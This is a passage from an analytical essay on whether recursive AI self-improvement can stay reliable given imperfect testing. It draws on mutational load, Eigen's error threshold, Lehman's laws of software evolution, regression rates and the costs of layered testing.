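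Hardt thinks that language models have weakened the old guarantee. They are trained on huge collections of web text, and nobody outside the developer knows how much of that text resembles the test. A weaker model may rank higher because more of its training data resembled the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them, which makes the comparison fairer but adds a training run to each test. In rankings that combine many tasks, adding a poor model can also change the order of the best ones.

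In Hardt's account, the hardest problem arises when models become better than the people who grade them. Developers can then use one model to judge another, but such judges are biased towards answers like their own. Statistical methods can correct this bias using a small number of answers that people have graded reliably. However, Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best such method helps no more than doubling the number of human-graded answers would. A system that grades its own successor is normally in this position if the successor is an improvement. For tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, self-grading could therefore reduce human grading by at most about half, however fast the system proposes upgrades.

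## When accepted errors accumulate faster than gains

Even a careful loop will accept some harmful upgrades. Whether the system still improves depends on how common they are and how much damage they do compared with the gains from good ones. Suppose that a share *f* of accepted upgrades is harmful, that each of these lowers capability by *h* on average, and that each of the others raises it by *g*. The average change per accepted upgrade is (1 − *f*)*g* − *fh*, which is positive only if

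*f* < *g*/(*g* + *h*)

If a good upgrade gains 2% and a harmful one loses 5%, the system improves as long as fewer than about 29% of accepted upgrades are harmful. The table shows the result of 100 accepted upgrades when gains and losses compound.

| Harmful share of accepted upgrades | Average change per upgrade | Capability after 100 upgrades (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.0% | 7.2 |
| 10% | +1.3% | 3.6 |
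| 20% | +0.6% | 1.7 |
| 30% | −0.1% | 0.86 |
| 40% | −0.8% | 0.42 |

Compounding lowers the limit slightly, to about 28%, because a system that has lost 5% needs a gain of more than 5% to recover.

The rule concerns accepted upgrades, so a loop can still improve when very few proposed upgrades help, if its tests are good. If half of the accepted upgrades do nothing, the limit for harmful ones falls from 29% to 14%. A large enough gain can outweigh many harmful edits, as the planted improvement did in the PACE experiments.

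The limit also falls as improvements get harder to find. If the typical gain shrinks to 0.2% while the typical harm stays at 5%, fewer than 4% of accepted upgrades can be harmful. Suppose instead that a good upgrade fixes 5% of the tasks the system fails, and a harmful one breaks 5% of the tasks it solves. If 10% of accepted upgrades are harmful, the system improves until it solves 90% of the tasks, where gains and losses balance. If 20% are harmful, it stops at 80%. In this model, false acceptances cap the system's performance rather than ruin it, and the developer has to make fewer of them to raise the cap.

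### Does any error rate doom a long chain?

According to a more pessimistic argument, a long enough chain of self-modifications must fail, however small the chance of error at each step. If each upgrade has a 1% chance of introducing an error, the chance of having no errors is 37% after 100 upgrades and about one in 23,000 after 1,000.

The arithmetic is right, but it gives only the chance of making no errors. To conclude that the system fails, one must also assume that a single error is fatal and that nobody can repair it. The break-even rule instead assumes that errors vary in size and that later gains can offset them.

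Real systems can make both kinds of error. A poor learning rate slightly reduces performance, while a bug in the code that lets an agent edit itself can end the loop. Saved copies make the second kind recoverable too, unless the fault also damages the copies or the tests that would reveal it. If a tiny share of upgrades is still fatal, the break-even rule is too optimistic, because it uses only averages. If one in every 1,000 accepted upgrades were fatal, half of the systems would fail within about 700 upgrades, even if they had been improving quickly until then.

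Even if every upgrade risks a fatal error, the chain of upgrades isn't certain to fail, provided the risk falls fast enough. If the first upgrade has a 1% chance of a fatal error and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the total chance of failure never exceeds 2%. The lifetime error budget of Wu and colleagues relies on the same fact.

### Mutational load and the error threshold

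Biologists have studied a similar problem for decades, because organisms make errors when they copy their genomes, and most errors that affect fitness are harmful. The geneticists J. B. S. Haldane and Hermann Muller calculated how much these errors lower a population's fitness. If each new genome carries *U* new harmful mutations on average, and their effects multiply, average fitness settles at about e^(−*U*) times that of a mutation-free individual. The fitness lost, 1 − e^(−*U*), is called the mutational load.

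*Does Mutation Rate Depend on Itself?* points out that the load doesn't depend on how harmful each mutation is, provided that the population is very large and the mutations act independently. Selection removes a very harmful mutation quickly, whereas a mild one survives for many generations and affects many carriers. A mutation that lowers fitness by 10% lasts about ten generations and one that lowers it by 0.1% lasts about a thousand, so both do the same total harm. Something similar would happen in software if engineers took a hundred times longer to find a fault that did a hundredth of the damage.

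Something in the simple model behind the formula must be wrong for humans. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* cites an estimate of 2.2 harmful mutations per human genome per generation, which implies a load of 89%. Each woman would then need about 18 children to keep the population stable. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* reports very little evidence that the formula is even roughly correct, though it may suit microbes, which have far fewer mutations per genome.

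A population that carries a load is stable, since selection removes mutations as fast as new ones arrive. The chemist Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, asked when this balance breaks down. Suppose that the fittest sequence has *L* sites, that each site has a probability *u* of a copying error, and that the sequence reproduces *σ* times as fast as its competitors. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − *u*)^*L*, so the fittest sequence persists only if

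*σ*(1 − *u*)^*L* > 1

For small *u*, *L* must therefore stay below about ln *σ*/*u*. If *σ* = 10 and *L* = 10,000, *u* must be below about 0.00023, or 2.3 errors per copy. Biologists call this limit the error threshold. The maximum length grows with the logarithm of the advantage *σ*, so raising *σ* from 10 to 100 only doubles it. Eigen concluded that copying must become more accurate as a species carries more information.

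The threshold depends on what the mutants are like. According to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, most studies unrealistically assume one best sequence and no lethal mutations. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) reduces the problem to two types of organism. In one example, the fitter type has three offspring and the other has two, but the fitter type loses twice as large a share of its offspring to mutation. When the fitter type loses half its offspring and the other loses a quarter, each leaves 1.5 working copies of itself. At any higher mutation rate, the less fit type takes over because it is more robust to mutation.

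### Pushing viruses past their limit

RNA viruses seem to be fairly close to the error threshold. A typical flavivirus has a genome of about 11,000 bases and makes roughly one error per copy, according to *The Role of the Flavivirus Replicase in Viral Diversity and Adaptation*. With *σ* = 10 the limit would be 2.3 errors per copy, but *σ* = 10 is only an illustration, so the comparison doesn't show much.

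If viruses are that close to the limit, a drug that causes more mutations might destroy them. This strategy is called lethal mutagenesis. *A Multi-Step Process of Viral Adaptation to a Mutagenic Nucleoside Analogue* says that experiments with several viruses have amply confirmed the prediction in cell cultures and in living hosts. *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold* cites a laboratory result in which doubling or tripling the mutation rate wiped out HIV-1.

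Researchers disagree about whether these viruses died because they crossed Eigen's threshold. Bull and colleagues argue that they did not. When a population crosses the threshold, a less fit but more robust type replaces the fittest one, and the population may go on growing, as in their example where each genome leaves 1.5 working copies. Extinction requires every type to leave fewer than one working copy of itself. Bull and colleagues wrote in 2005 that nobody had yet demonstrated a true error catastrophe experimentally. The HIV study describes poliovirus as a demonstrated case, but agrees that a virus's extinction doesn't by itself show that it crossed the threshold. The virus might die out, for example, because defective genomes use up resources that working ones need.

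Viruses can also survive the treatment. In *SARS-CoV-2 Error Catastrophe Under Molnupiravir*, Tomita, Miyazaki and colleagues (2026) exposed the virus that causes COVID-19 to rising doses of a mutation-causing drug, and it persisted with reduced fitness. *A molnupiravir-associated mutational signature in global SARS-CoV-2 genomes* found that some lineages mutated by the drug had spread to other people. The virus experiments support the general idea that too many errors can destroy a self-copying system, but they don't confirm Eigen's formula. They also suggest separating two kinds of failure in self-improving AI. A loop may lose its best version and continue with a worse one, or it may stop working altogether.

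### Muller's ratchet and the drift barrier

Eigen's threshold applies even to an infinite population. Small populations also lose good genes by chance. In a process called Muller's ratchet, the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations in a small asexual population may all happen to leave no offspring. Unless a later mutation reverses the damage, the population can't get such individuals back, and those with the next-fewest harmful mutations may eventually disappear in the same way.

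The decline caused by the ratchet may eventually stop. In *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007) kept populations of a bacteria-infecting virus small enough for chance to overwhelm selection. Fitness fell and then levelled off, mainly because beneficial mutations became much more common as fitness declined. A degraded AI system might likewise become easier to improve, which would raise *g* and let it tolerate a larger share of harmful upgrades.

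The biologist Michael Lynch used the weakness of selection in small populations to explain why copying errors persist. Most harmful mutations do little damage, so a gene that slightly raises the mutation rate lowers its carriers' fitness only a little. If that disadvantage is much smaller than one divided by the effective population size (roughly, the number of individuals that contribute to the next generation), chance affects whether the gene spreads more than selection does. Copying accuracy therefore improves until the next improvement is too small for selection to favour reliably. Biologists call this limit the drift barrier.

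Evidence from distantly related species fits the theory well. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, compared 14 species and found that insertions and deletions were rarer in species with larger effective populations. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal species?* finds it less clear that the theory explains the differences among mammals.

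A laboratory study, *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, adds evidence that cells could copy DNA more accurately than they do. When researchers deleted a DNA repair system from asexual microbes, some populations quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means. The study also suggests that when one layer of error correction improves, selection on the other layers relaxes. Similarly, a developer who adds a strong final test might then give less attention to the earlier ones.

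### From genomes to self-modifying software

Each quantity in the biology has a rough counterpart in a self-improvement loop, but most of the counterparts behave differently.

| Biology | Nearest counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| *U*, new harmful mutations per genome | Harmful upgrades accepted per round | Tests remove many harmful upgrades before adoption |
| *L*, genome length | Number of parts that must keep working | Computers copy unchanged parts exactly |
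| *u*, chance of an error at each site | Chance that a round breaks a given part | The risk depends on what the upgrade edits |
| *σ*, advantage of the fittest sequence | How strongly the loop favours its best version | The developer can simply save that version |
| Effective population size | Amount of test evidence | The developer can collect more |

The difference between directed upgrades and undirected mutations may matter less than it seems. *Quasispecies Theory and the Behavior of RNA Viruses* reports that about 60% of spontaneous mutations in one RNA virus are harmful, and Karpathy's autoresearch agent rejected 97% of its own deliberate edits. The timing of the test matters more. A harmful mutation hurts its living carriers before natural selection removes it, whereas a developer can test an upgrade on a copy before adopting it and delete the copy if the upgrade is bad.

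The analogy is weakened further because developers can restore earlier versions. Bull and colleagues show that even a small rate of back mutation, which turns the less fit type into the fitter one, removes the strict threshold, although a very small rate makes little practical difference. Restoring a saved version is a perfect back mutation that the developer can make at any time. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept an archive of old versions, so it had this protection.

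A loop that keeps only one current version also has no population in which a fittest type could compete with mutants. Bull and colleagues describe a closer biological case, in which mutations are so rare that each one spreads or disappears before the next arises. The population then wanders from one type to another, spending more time at the fitter ones. Population size matters more here than the mutation rate, because a small population is worse at keeping good types. In self-improvement, the equivalent of population size is the amount of evidence behind each decision.

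Eigen's limit on length is the part of his theory that applies least well to self-improving programs. Longer genomes suffer more errors because copying can introduce an error at any site. A program can double in size without doubling the number of errors per upgrade, unless changes to one part often disturb others. Successors trained on their predecessor's output are closer to Eigen's case, because the whole system is copied imperfectly. Repeating this training can cause model collapse, in which output becomes less varied with each generation.

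There seems to be no published work that applies Eigen's error threshold to self-improving AI, though the literature is scattered and some may exist. The closest is probably *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), which uses an older idea from the mathematician John von Neumann. He thought that a machine below some critical level of complexity could build only machines simpler than itself, while one above it could build more complex ones. The 2026 paper hypothesizes that an AI crosses a similar threshold when it can obtain and use a sufficiently complete description of itself. This threshold concerns self-knowledge and includes no error rate, so nobody could use it to calculate how accurate the tests in a self-improvement loop must be.

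### Losses too small for the tests to see

The drift barrier carries over best from evolution to self-improvement, because it requires only a process that chooses between versions on limited evidence, not copying errors or a population of rivals. Such a process accepts losses too small for that evidence to detect, and enough of them can add up to a large loss.

Suppose each upgrade brings a real gain on the main benchmark but lowers performance on long research projects by 0.1 percentage points. Reliably detecting one such loss could take 21 million paired test items, according to Wu and colleagues' formula, but after 200 upgrades the system would be 20 percentage points worse at long projects.

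Here the developer has an advantage over natural selection, which can't compare living organisms with their distant ancestors. A test of only about 530 items would reveal a 20-point loss between the version from 200 upgrades ago and the current one, as long as the test included long projects. A loop that compares each version only with the one before it may miss such a decline, so an occasional comparison with a much older version is useful.

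Finding the cause is harder. If the developer tests the version from 100 upgrades ago, the difference is 10 points and the test takes about 2,100 items. Each time the developer halves the range of upgrades again, the test needs four times as many items. The developer can soon narrow the problem down to a few dozen upgrades, but identifying each small loss would again take tests with millions of items. Going back to the old version would remove the losses, but also the gains from 200 upgrades.

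The burden of proof also affects how many small losses get through. Suppose agents propose 100 changes that each lower overall performance by 0.1 points. If the developer requires evidence of improvement and uses a test with a 5% error rate, at most about five changes pass on average, and the system loses at most about half a point. If the developer accepts any change that doesn't clearly lower performance, about 95 pass and the system loses about 9.5 points. Developers may well use the second rule for changes that make code tidier or cheaper to run.

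Lynch's theory is about the accuracy of copying, and its closest parallel here is an upgrade to the checking procedure. In the earlier example, where helpful upgrades gain 2% and harmful ones lose 5%, a new procedure that raises the harmful share of accepted upgrades from 10% to 11% lowers the average gain per upgrade only from 1.30% to 1.23%. To measure the change in the harmful share directly, the developer would need to know the true effect of roughly 16,000 accepted upgrades under each procedure. Small declines in checking quality could therefore go unnoticed for a long time, though the developer could find larger ones with less effort by planting known faults and counting how many the tests catch.

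### A theorem about imperfect self-modifiers

A theorem about self-modifying agents seems at first to support the pessimistic view of long chains. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) considers an agent that, at each step, receives between 0 and 1 unit of reward and chooses the policy, or decision rule, it will use at the next step. The agent values a reward one step later *γ* times as much as a reward now, where *γ* is less than 1. It is nearly rational, in that its plan at the start is worth at most *ε* less than the best possible plan.

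They prove that the expected future reward the agent has lost by step *t*, valued from that step, can be as large as about

min(*ε*/*γ*^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − *γ*))

The first term grows exponentially with *t*, and the second is the most any agent could lose. With *γ* = 0.9 and *ε* = 0.1, the agent starts within 1% of the maximum value of 10, but by step 45 it can lose all the remaining value.

The proof relies on discounting. A loss of *δ* at step *t* counts for only *γ*^(*t*−1)*δ* at the start, so a nearly rational agent can plan a very large loss if the loss is far enough away. In the paper's example, the agent adopts a series of policies that all take the best action until a certain step and the worst action forever after. It performs perfectly for 44 steps and then fails completely because from the start it gave so little weight to what would happen later, not because small mistakes piled up.

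The result also depends on strong assumptions. The agent can change itself in any way at any time, no human can correct it, and it runs forever. It discounts the future exponentially, and neither its rewards nor its beliefs about the world depend directly on its self-modifications. The formula describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say such agents won't necessarily do this badly. They measure the loss by the agent's original goals, so the loss could reflect goal risk as well as competence risk.

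Mistaken beliefs have a milder effect in the same model. If an agent always chooses the best option according to slightly wrong beliefs, self-modification doesn't make its worst-case loss grow over time, because the agent has no reason to adopt a policy that it expects to do worse. A developer who misjudges an upgrade because of a noisy test resembles this agent in some ways, so the theorem gives little support to the claim that testing errors must grow exponentially.

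It does give a reason to check for delayed effects and to keep checking. The loss can grow exponentially because the agent has to be nearly rational only at the start. If it also had to be within *ε* of the best plan at every later step, judged from that step onward, its loss at any step could not exceed *ε*.

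## Whether a continually modified system becomes harder to change safely

In the break-even rule, the harmful share of accepted upgrades is constant. If each change to a system makes the next one more likely to break something, that share rises, and a loop that improves the system at first may eventually pass the break-even point. Software engineers have debated since the 1970s whether this happens in large programs, and they have records of programs modified over decades.

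### Twenty-one releases of OS/360

The argument began with OS/360, the operating system for a family of IBM mainframes. Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, analysed data from 21 of its releases. For each release, they recorded how many modules (separate pieces of code) the system contained, how many of them programmers worked on, and how many days had passed since the previous release. They used the share of modules that programmers had to work on as a rough measure of complexity.

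The system grew by about 200 modules per release. Programmers handled about 11 modules a day throughout, despite large changes in staffing, methods and tools. But the share of modules they handled rose with each release, and was roughly 0.14 + 0.0012*R*² for release *R*. The table combines these three trends.

| | Release 10 | Release 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Modules in the system | 2,760 | 4,760 |
| Share of modules handled | 26% | 62% |
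| Modules handled | 720 | 2,950 |
| Modules handled for each one added | 3.6 | 15 |
| Days needed at 11 modules a day | 65 | 270 |

By these trends, adding 200 modules took about four times as much work at release 20 as at release 10. The number of days is approximate because work on different releases overlapped. Belady and Lehman also admit that their measure of complexity is inadequate, because it doesn't distinguish a program that has become tangled from a more ambitious release.

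There also seemed to be a limit on how much the system could grow in each release, and that limit hardly changed in almost a decade. Net growth stayed below about 400 modules in all but three releases. One of those three was so poor that the team had to follow it with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two brought late deliveries and disappointing performance, and after one of them the system split into at least two separate systems.

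Belady and Lehman attribute part of this difficulty to a lack of real use. Testers can't foresee everything customers will do with a program, so customers find new faults in each release. If programmers make too many changes between releases, these faults build up and become entangled, which makes them much harder to sort out. An AI developer that applies hundreds of internal upgrades before anyone outside uses the result could have the same problem.

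### Lehman's eight laws

Meir Lehman turned these observations into three laws of software evolution and later expanded the list to eight. The laws apply to programs that do a job in the real world, which are never finished because the world keeps changing. They don't cover programs that only have to meet a fixed mathematical specification, since those are finished once they are correct.

*The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviewed attempts to test the laws on open-source software, whose full history anyone can inspect. The table counts the results of the nine main analyses, some of which did not test every law.

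| Law | Content | Results |
|---|---|---|
| I. Continuing change | A program in use must keep adapting or it becomes less satisfactory | 9 support |
| II. Increasing complexity | Complexity rises unless someone works to contain it | 1 supports, 8 contradict |
| III. Self-regulation | Feedback keeps growth close to a regular long-term trend | 3 support (1 partly), 5 contradict |
| IV. Organisational stability | The rate of useful work stays roughly constant | 2 support, 7 contradict (1 partly) |
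| V. Conservation of familiarity | People's need to keep understanding the program limits how much each release can change | 2 support, 4 contradict, 1 mixed |
| VI. Continuing growth | A program must keep gaining functions to satisfy its users | 9 support |
| VII. Declining quality | Quality seems to fall unless developers adapt the program to a changing world | 1 supports, 3 contradict |
| VIII. Feedback system | Development is a feedback process with many loops | 1 partly supports, 1 contradicts |

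The first two laws matter most for recursive self-improvement. Under the law of continuing change, a system left unmodified to avoid the risks of modification becomes less useful. Under the law of increasing complexity, each modification adds dependencies between parts, which make later modifications harder.

Developers who spend effort tidying up a program have less left for adding to it. Lehman, in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, concludes that growth slows as a program ages, whether or not its developers tidy it up. His argument assumes limited resources. This is true of a software team with a budget, but advocates of an intelligence explosion expect the system's own labour to grow as it improves.

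### How a fix causes a new fault

Changing one part of a system can cause a regression in any other part it affects. Suppose a module interacts with ten others, and changing it has an independent 1% chance of breaking each one. The change then has about a 10% chance of breaking something. With 100 such interactions, the chance rises to about 63%.

A program can grow without increasing this risk. If engineers divide it so that each module interacts with only ten others, the risk stays at about 10% however many modules they add. The program becomes harder to change safely when each module interacts with more of the others, which tends to happen when people make quick changes without regard for the overall design.

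The best-known estimate of this risk comes from Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of OS/360. In a passage of *The Mythical Man-Month* that Software Quotes reproduces, he puts the chance that a fix introduces another fault at 20 to 50%. Even a subtle fault shows up as a failure in one place, so the person fixing it tends to repair that place and miss the effects elsewhere. That person usually didn't write the code and is often a junior programmer.

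Brooks's figure may be too high for ordinary software. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes a later estimate by the software researcher Capers Jones that about 7% of repairs introduce a new fault. But the rate has exceeded 20% in very complex and badly structured programs.

New faults at either estimated rate would not stop a self-improvement loop. If each fix has a probability *b* of creating one new fault, clearing up an original fault takes 1/(1 − *b*) fixes on average. That is 1.08 fixes at Jones's 7%, 1.25 at 20% and 2 at 50%. The work grows without limit only if *b* approaches 1. The brake argument therefore holds only if the risk keeps rising as the system grows.

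Belady and Lehman show what a rising burden could do in a simple model. A team works *h* hours a week, repairing a fault takes *R* hours, and each hour of work creates *F* new faults. In addition, each module in the program produces *D* faults a week. Whatever time the team doesn't spend on repairs goes into adding modules, so growth stops when repairs take up all of it. The maximum number of modules is

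*m* = *h*(1 − *RF*)/(*RD*)

Suppose that *h* = 1,000, *R* = 5, *F* = 0.1 and *D* = 0.05. The program can never exceed 2,000 modules. If better tools halve the time per repair, the limit triples to 6,000, because the team spends less time on each fault in the existing code and on each fault its own work creates. If *D* is zero, there is no limit.

This limit depends on a workforce of fixed size. In recursive self-improvement, the system supplies much of the labour, so *h* may rise with *m*. With the original numbers, the limit disappears if each module adds more than half an hour of labour a week. The program then grows exponentially, even though a larger program still produces more faults. But a larger program isn't necessarily more capable, so whether AI systems would meet this condition is an empirical question.

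### Linux and the law of increasing complexity

The main evidence against Lehman's second law comes from Linux, an open-source operating system. Herraiz and colleagues report that Godfrey and Tu measured the size of its kernel (the central part) in 2000 and found that it was growing faster than linearly. Lehman had expected a program to grow more slowly as it aged. He called Linux an anomaly and objected that the study counted lines of code, whereas his own work had counted modules.

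Later work made Linux look less exceptional in some ways. From release 2.5, the kernel's growth became linear. Israeli and Feitelson (2010) examined its parts separately and found that the earlier curve was the sum of linear segments. Robles, Amor and colleagues (2005) studied a larger set of open-source programs and rarely saw faster-than-linear growth; many of the programs grew linearly. A study of 8,621 projects found faster-than-linear growth in about 40%, mostly large projects with many contributors. Steady growth is still better than that of OS/360, where each addition took longer than the last.

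Much of the Linux kernel consists of drivers, which let it work with particular devices. A driver for one printer rarely affects a driver for another, so developers can add thousands of drivers with few interactions between them. That may be why the kernel's growth hasn't slowed as it got larger. An AI system that gains abilities through separate tools might grow in a similar way.

These studies don't rule out that changes became harder to make. The number of people working on a successful open-source project often rises, so the project can grow faster even while each person gets less done. The second law also makes an exception when people work to keep complexity down, and most of the studies measured size but not how much of that work people did. A program that grows quickly because its developers keep simplifying it is consistent with the law.

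Direct measures of complexity have problems too. One common measure counts the independent paths through each function, a small unit of code. The average count fell in Linux, partly because developers added many simple functions, which lowered the average without simplifying the complicated ones.

Still, Herraiz and colleagues conclude that open-source programs did not become harder to change. Earlier, in 1988, Pirzada compared versions of the Unix operating system and found that growth slowed over time in commercial versions, as Lehman expected, but sped up in academic ones. This suggests that the way people work may matter more than a program's age. Pirzada thought commercial pressure both constrained growth and encouraged developers to let the structure deteriorate. A race between AI companies could put similar pressure on self-improving systems.

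Lehman acknowledged that he had at most about twenty data points for any one system. The evidence supports a modest version of his second law. Large programs can become harder to change, and preventing this takes work, but there is no general rate at which it must happen.

### Rules that agents write for themselves

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let AI agents write new rules for their own behaviour. Of the 383 rules that failed a replay of earlier tasks, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but broken something that worked before. In one of the five set-ups whose progress the researchers tracked, performance relative to an agent without such rules fell as the number of individually approved rules rose from 13 to 70.

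Another 420 rules passed the replay test, so about a third of the rules that fixed their target also broke something else. This is within Brooks's range for human programmers. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers replayed at most two protected cases for each rule. It could also be lower, because agents' performance varies between runs and some of the apparent damage may have been chance.

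The evidence that approved rules cause harm in combination is weaker. Even if rules never affected performance over time, a trend this strong would appear in at least one of five set-ups about one time in ten. Agents with self-written rules scored higher than agents without them in all 16 comparisons, although the difference was statistically clear in only two. Overall, any harm from accumulating rules seems to have been smaller than the rules' benefit.

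Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the decline occurred because the rules conflicted or because the agent had too much text to attend to. If the rules conflicted, the agent should compare each new rule with the existing ones before adopting it. If there was too much text, the agent could remove or combine old rules. The researchers retested the full set of rules on stored cases, but they checked for a drop of at least 5 points on a single case, while the decline consisted of smaller losses spread over many tasks.

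### The complexity brake and lossy self-improvement

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. He called this the complexity brake. Lambert quotes a summary that supports the claim with the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900 and then declined. But patents differ greatly in value, and their number is weak evidence of how hard it is to improve an AI system.

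The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions Allen had criticised, replied that the genome contains far less information than a full list of the brain's connections would. Much of the brain's structure must therefore come from repeated patterns, which researchers don't have to work out one by one. AI developers later avoided part of the problem in another way. They made progress by training large networks without understanding most of what the networks learn. This lack of understanding does make checking harder, because developers can't easily predict what a change will break and have to test for it.

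Lambert thinks a version of Allen's brake still applies. He expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI does more and more of the work of building AI but friction cancels much of the benefit, so progress looks roughly linear in retrospect.

Lambert argues that AI agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best human researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training (the training that turns a raw language model into a useful product) lies in getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. This part of his argument is the most closely tied to checking. If an upgrade has a 2% chance of harming each of 50 abilities, independently, only about 36% of upgrades harm none of them.

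He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. He cites Amdahl's law, which limits how much parallel work can speed up a task. If a tenth of the task can't run in parallel, even an unlimited number of agents can't make it more than ten times faster. Finally, he expects people to keep deciding who gets expensive computing resources, though he considers this a minor source of friction.

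The best answer to Lambert is that most of this friction comes from human limits that may not last. If AI systems learn to choose research tasks and manage other agents, the number of tasks a person can invent each day will no longer limit progress. A developer can also automate tests of many abilities and reject any upgrade that damages an important one. Progress can accelerate even if each step gets harder, as long as research ability grows faster than the difficulty.

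Lambert could reply that current models are bad at managing many goals, and that nobody has shown they will learn to do it by practising on narrower tasks. One speed-up, like the one METR later found at Anthropic, is compatible with this, because he also expected a big step in 2026 as AI refined the whole development process. A series of ever larger speed-ups would be strong evidence against his view.

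### Rewriting the system from scratch

A self-improving system could replace old code instead of continuing to patch it. Under the 1976 form of Lehman's first law, a program keeps changing only until it becomes more cost-effective to "freeze and recreate it". Lehman (1980) writes that engineers improve computer hardware by designing a new model, whereas programmers usually add functions to an existing structure. If AI makes rewriting quick, software could become more like hardware in this respect.

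A simple calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose that a rewrite takes *K* hours, and that complexity adds *c* hours of work to the first upgrade after it, 2*c* to the second, and so on. If the developer rewrites the program after every *n* upgrades, the extra work per upgrade averages about

*K*/*n* + *cn*/2

The average extra work per upgrade is smallest when *n* = √(2*K*/*c*), where it equals √(2*Kc*). With *K* = 10,000 and *c* = 0.5, the developer should rewrite the program every 200 upgrades, and each upgrade takes 100 extra hours on average. If AI cuts the work of a rewrite to 100 hours, the best interval is 20 upgrades, and the average extra work falls to 10 hours per upgrade.

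Regular rewriting therefore keeps the extra work per upgrade roughly constant, when it would otherwise keep growing. Some extra work remains, and a larger program takes more work to rewrite. If *K* grows a hundredfold, the extra work per upgrade grows tenfold. Still, the extra work grows much more slowly than the program, which seriously weakens the claim that complexity must eventually stop progress.

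A recent example suggests that *K* has fallen a lot. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, described porting about 535,000 lines of it to the programming language Rust in 11 days. That is almost 49,000 lines a day, too many for anyone to write by hand or review closely.

Bun was a favourable case for testing. Many of its tests are JavaScript programs, which can run on either version whatever language Bun is written in. Where no test exists, engineers can give both versions the same input and compare the outputs, and the old version's output is right in most cases. Without the tests and the old version, a fast translation would have left the developer with half a million lines of code of unknown quality. The 11 days don't include the years people spent writing tests and finding faults through real use.

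Comparing outputs works for a port because it should behave like the original. But an upgrade is meant to change some behaviour, and comparing it with the old version isn't enough to tell whether the change is an improvement. A system could first rewrite its code without changing what it does, then upgrade the cleaner version. This would make each upgrade less likely to cause a regression, but the developer would still have to find out whether it helped.

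A rewrite can also lose behavior that no test covers. Old programs often contain odd-looking lines that somebody added after a rare failure, and a rewrite may leave them out. Comparing the two versions on records of real use would catch many of these omissions, but probably not those that matter only in the rarest situations.

### Whether learned weights age

Neural network weights and code don't deteriorate while they stay the same, but repeated changes could make them harder to change again. When developers train an existing model on new material, it can lose earlier abilities because the training alters weights that older tasks also use. This is called catastrophic interference. After many rounds of further training, a network may also become slower to learn new things.

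Weights are in one respect harder to change safely than old code, because any weight in a network may contribute to many abilities, whereas a programmer can divide a program into modules and limit how they interact. Even the first round of further training can therefore cause regressions almost anywhere, so developers need to test a wide range of abilities after it. Mixing old material into the new training data reduces these regressions but lengthens the training.

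Developers can remove the entangled changes from earlier rounds by training a new model from random starting weights, though the new model may inherit some of them if it learns from the old model's output. In this sense weights age less than code, because every full training run is a rewrite. But such a run uses far more resources than porting a program, and developers can't expect the new model to have exactly the same abilities as the old one, so they need to test every ability again.

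The developer keeps the training system from one model to the next, which consists of the code, the data and the accumulated decisions about how to combine them. This is a large program that many people and AI agents modify, so Lehman's laws apply to it more naturally than to the weights. An old fix to the data may cause trouble with a new architecture. Lambert thinks that building leading models keeps getting more complex. If so, the part of a self-improving AI that becomes harder to change safely is probably the training system that produces its weights. Developers can rewrite the training system's code quickly, but they can't confirm that the new version trains equally good models without training some.

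## What realistic tests cost in time, money and measuring tools

A full training run is one of the most expensive tests in AI development, so developers put a proposed change through quicker tests first. Suppose an agent proposes a new way of choosing which web pages a model learns from. A unit test, a short program that checks the output of one piece of code against the correct result, shows within seconds whether the code picks the pages it should. The developer then trains a small model on those pages, and perhaps a larger one, and scores it on benchmarks to see whether the pages make a better model. If the change still looks good, it goes into the next full-scale model, and after release the developer learns how well that model works for its users.

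| Test | Typical time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Seconds to minutes | Whether correct code makes a better model |
| Small training run | Minutes to days | Effects that grow, shrink or reverse in larger models |
| Benchmarks on a trained model | Hours to weeks | Abilities that the items don't cover or can't score |
| Full-scale training run | Weeks to months | Which of many combined changes helped |
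| Use in the field | Days to months | Rare failures, and faults that users don't notice |

Running the quick tests first greatly reduces the total cost. Suppose a unit test costs 1 unit, a small training run 100, a larger run with benchmarks 5,000 and a full-scale run a million. Of 1,000 proposals, 400 pass the unit tests, 40 of those pass the small run, and 4 of those pass the larger run and are tested together in one full-scale run. The total is about 1.24 million units. Giving every proposal its own full-scale run would cost a billion, about 800 times as much.

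However, the full-scale run makes up 81% of the smaller bill and the unit tests less than 0.1%, so an AI that made unit tests free would hardly change the total. Early tests also reject some good ideas. If three tests in a row each pass 90% of real improvements, 27% never reach the full-scale run.

### Is checking easier than finding?

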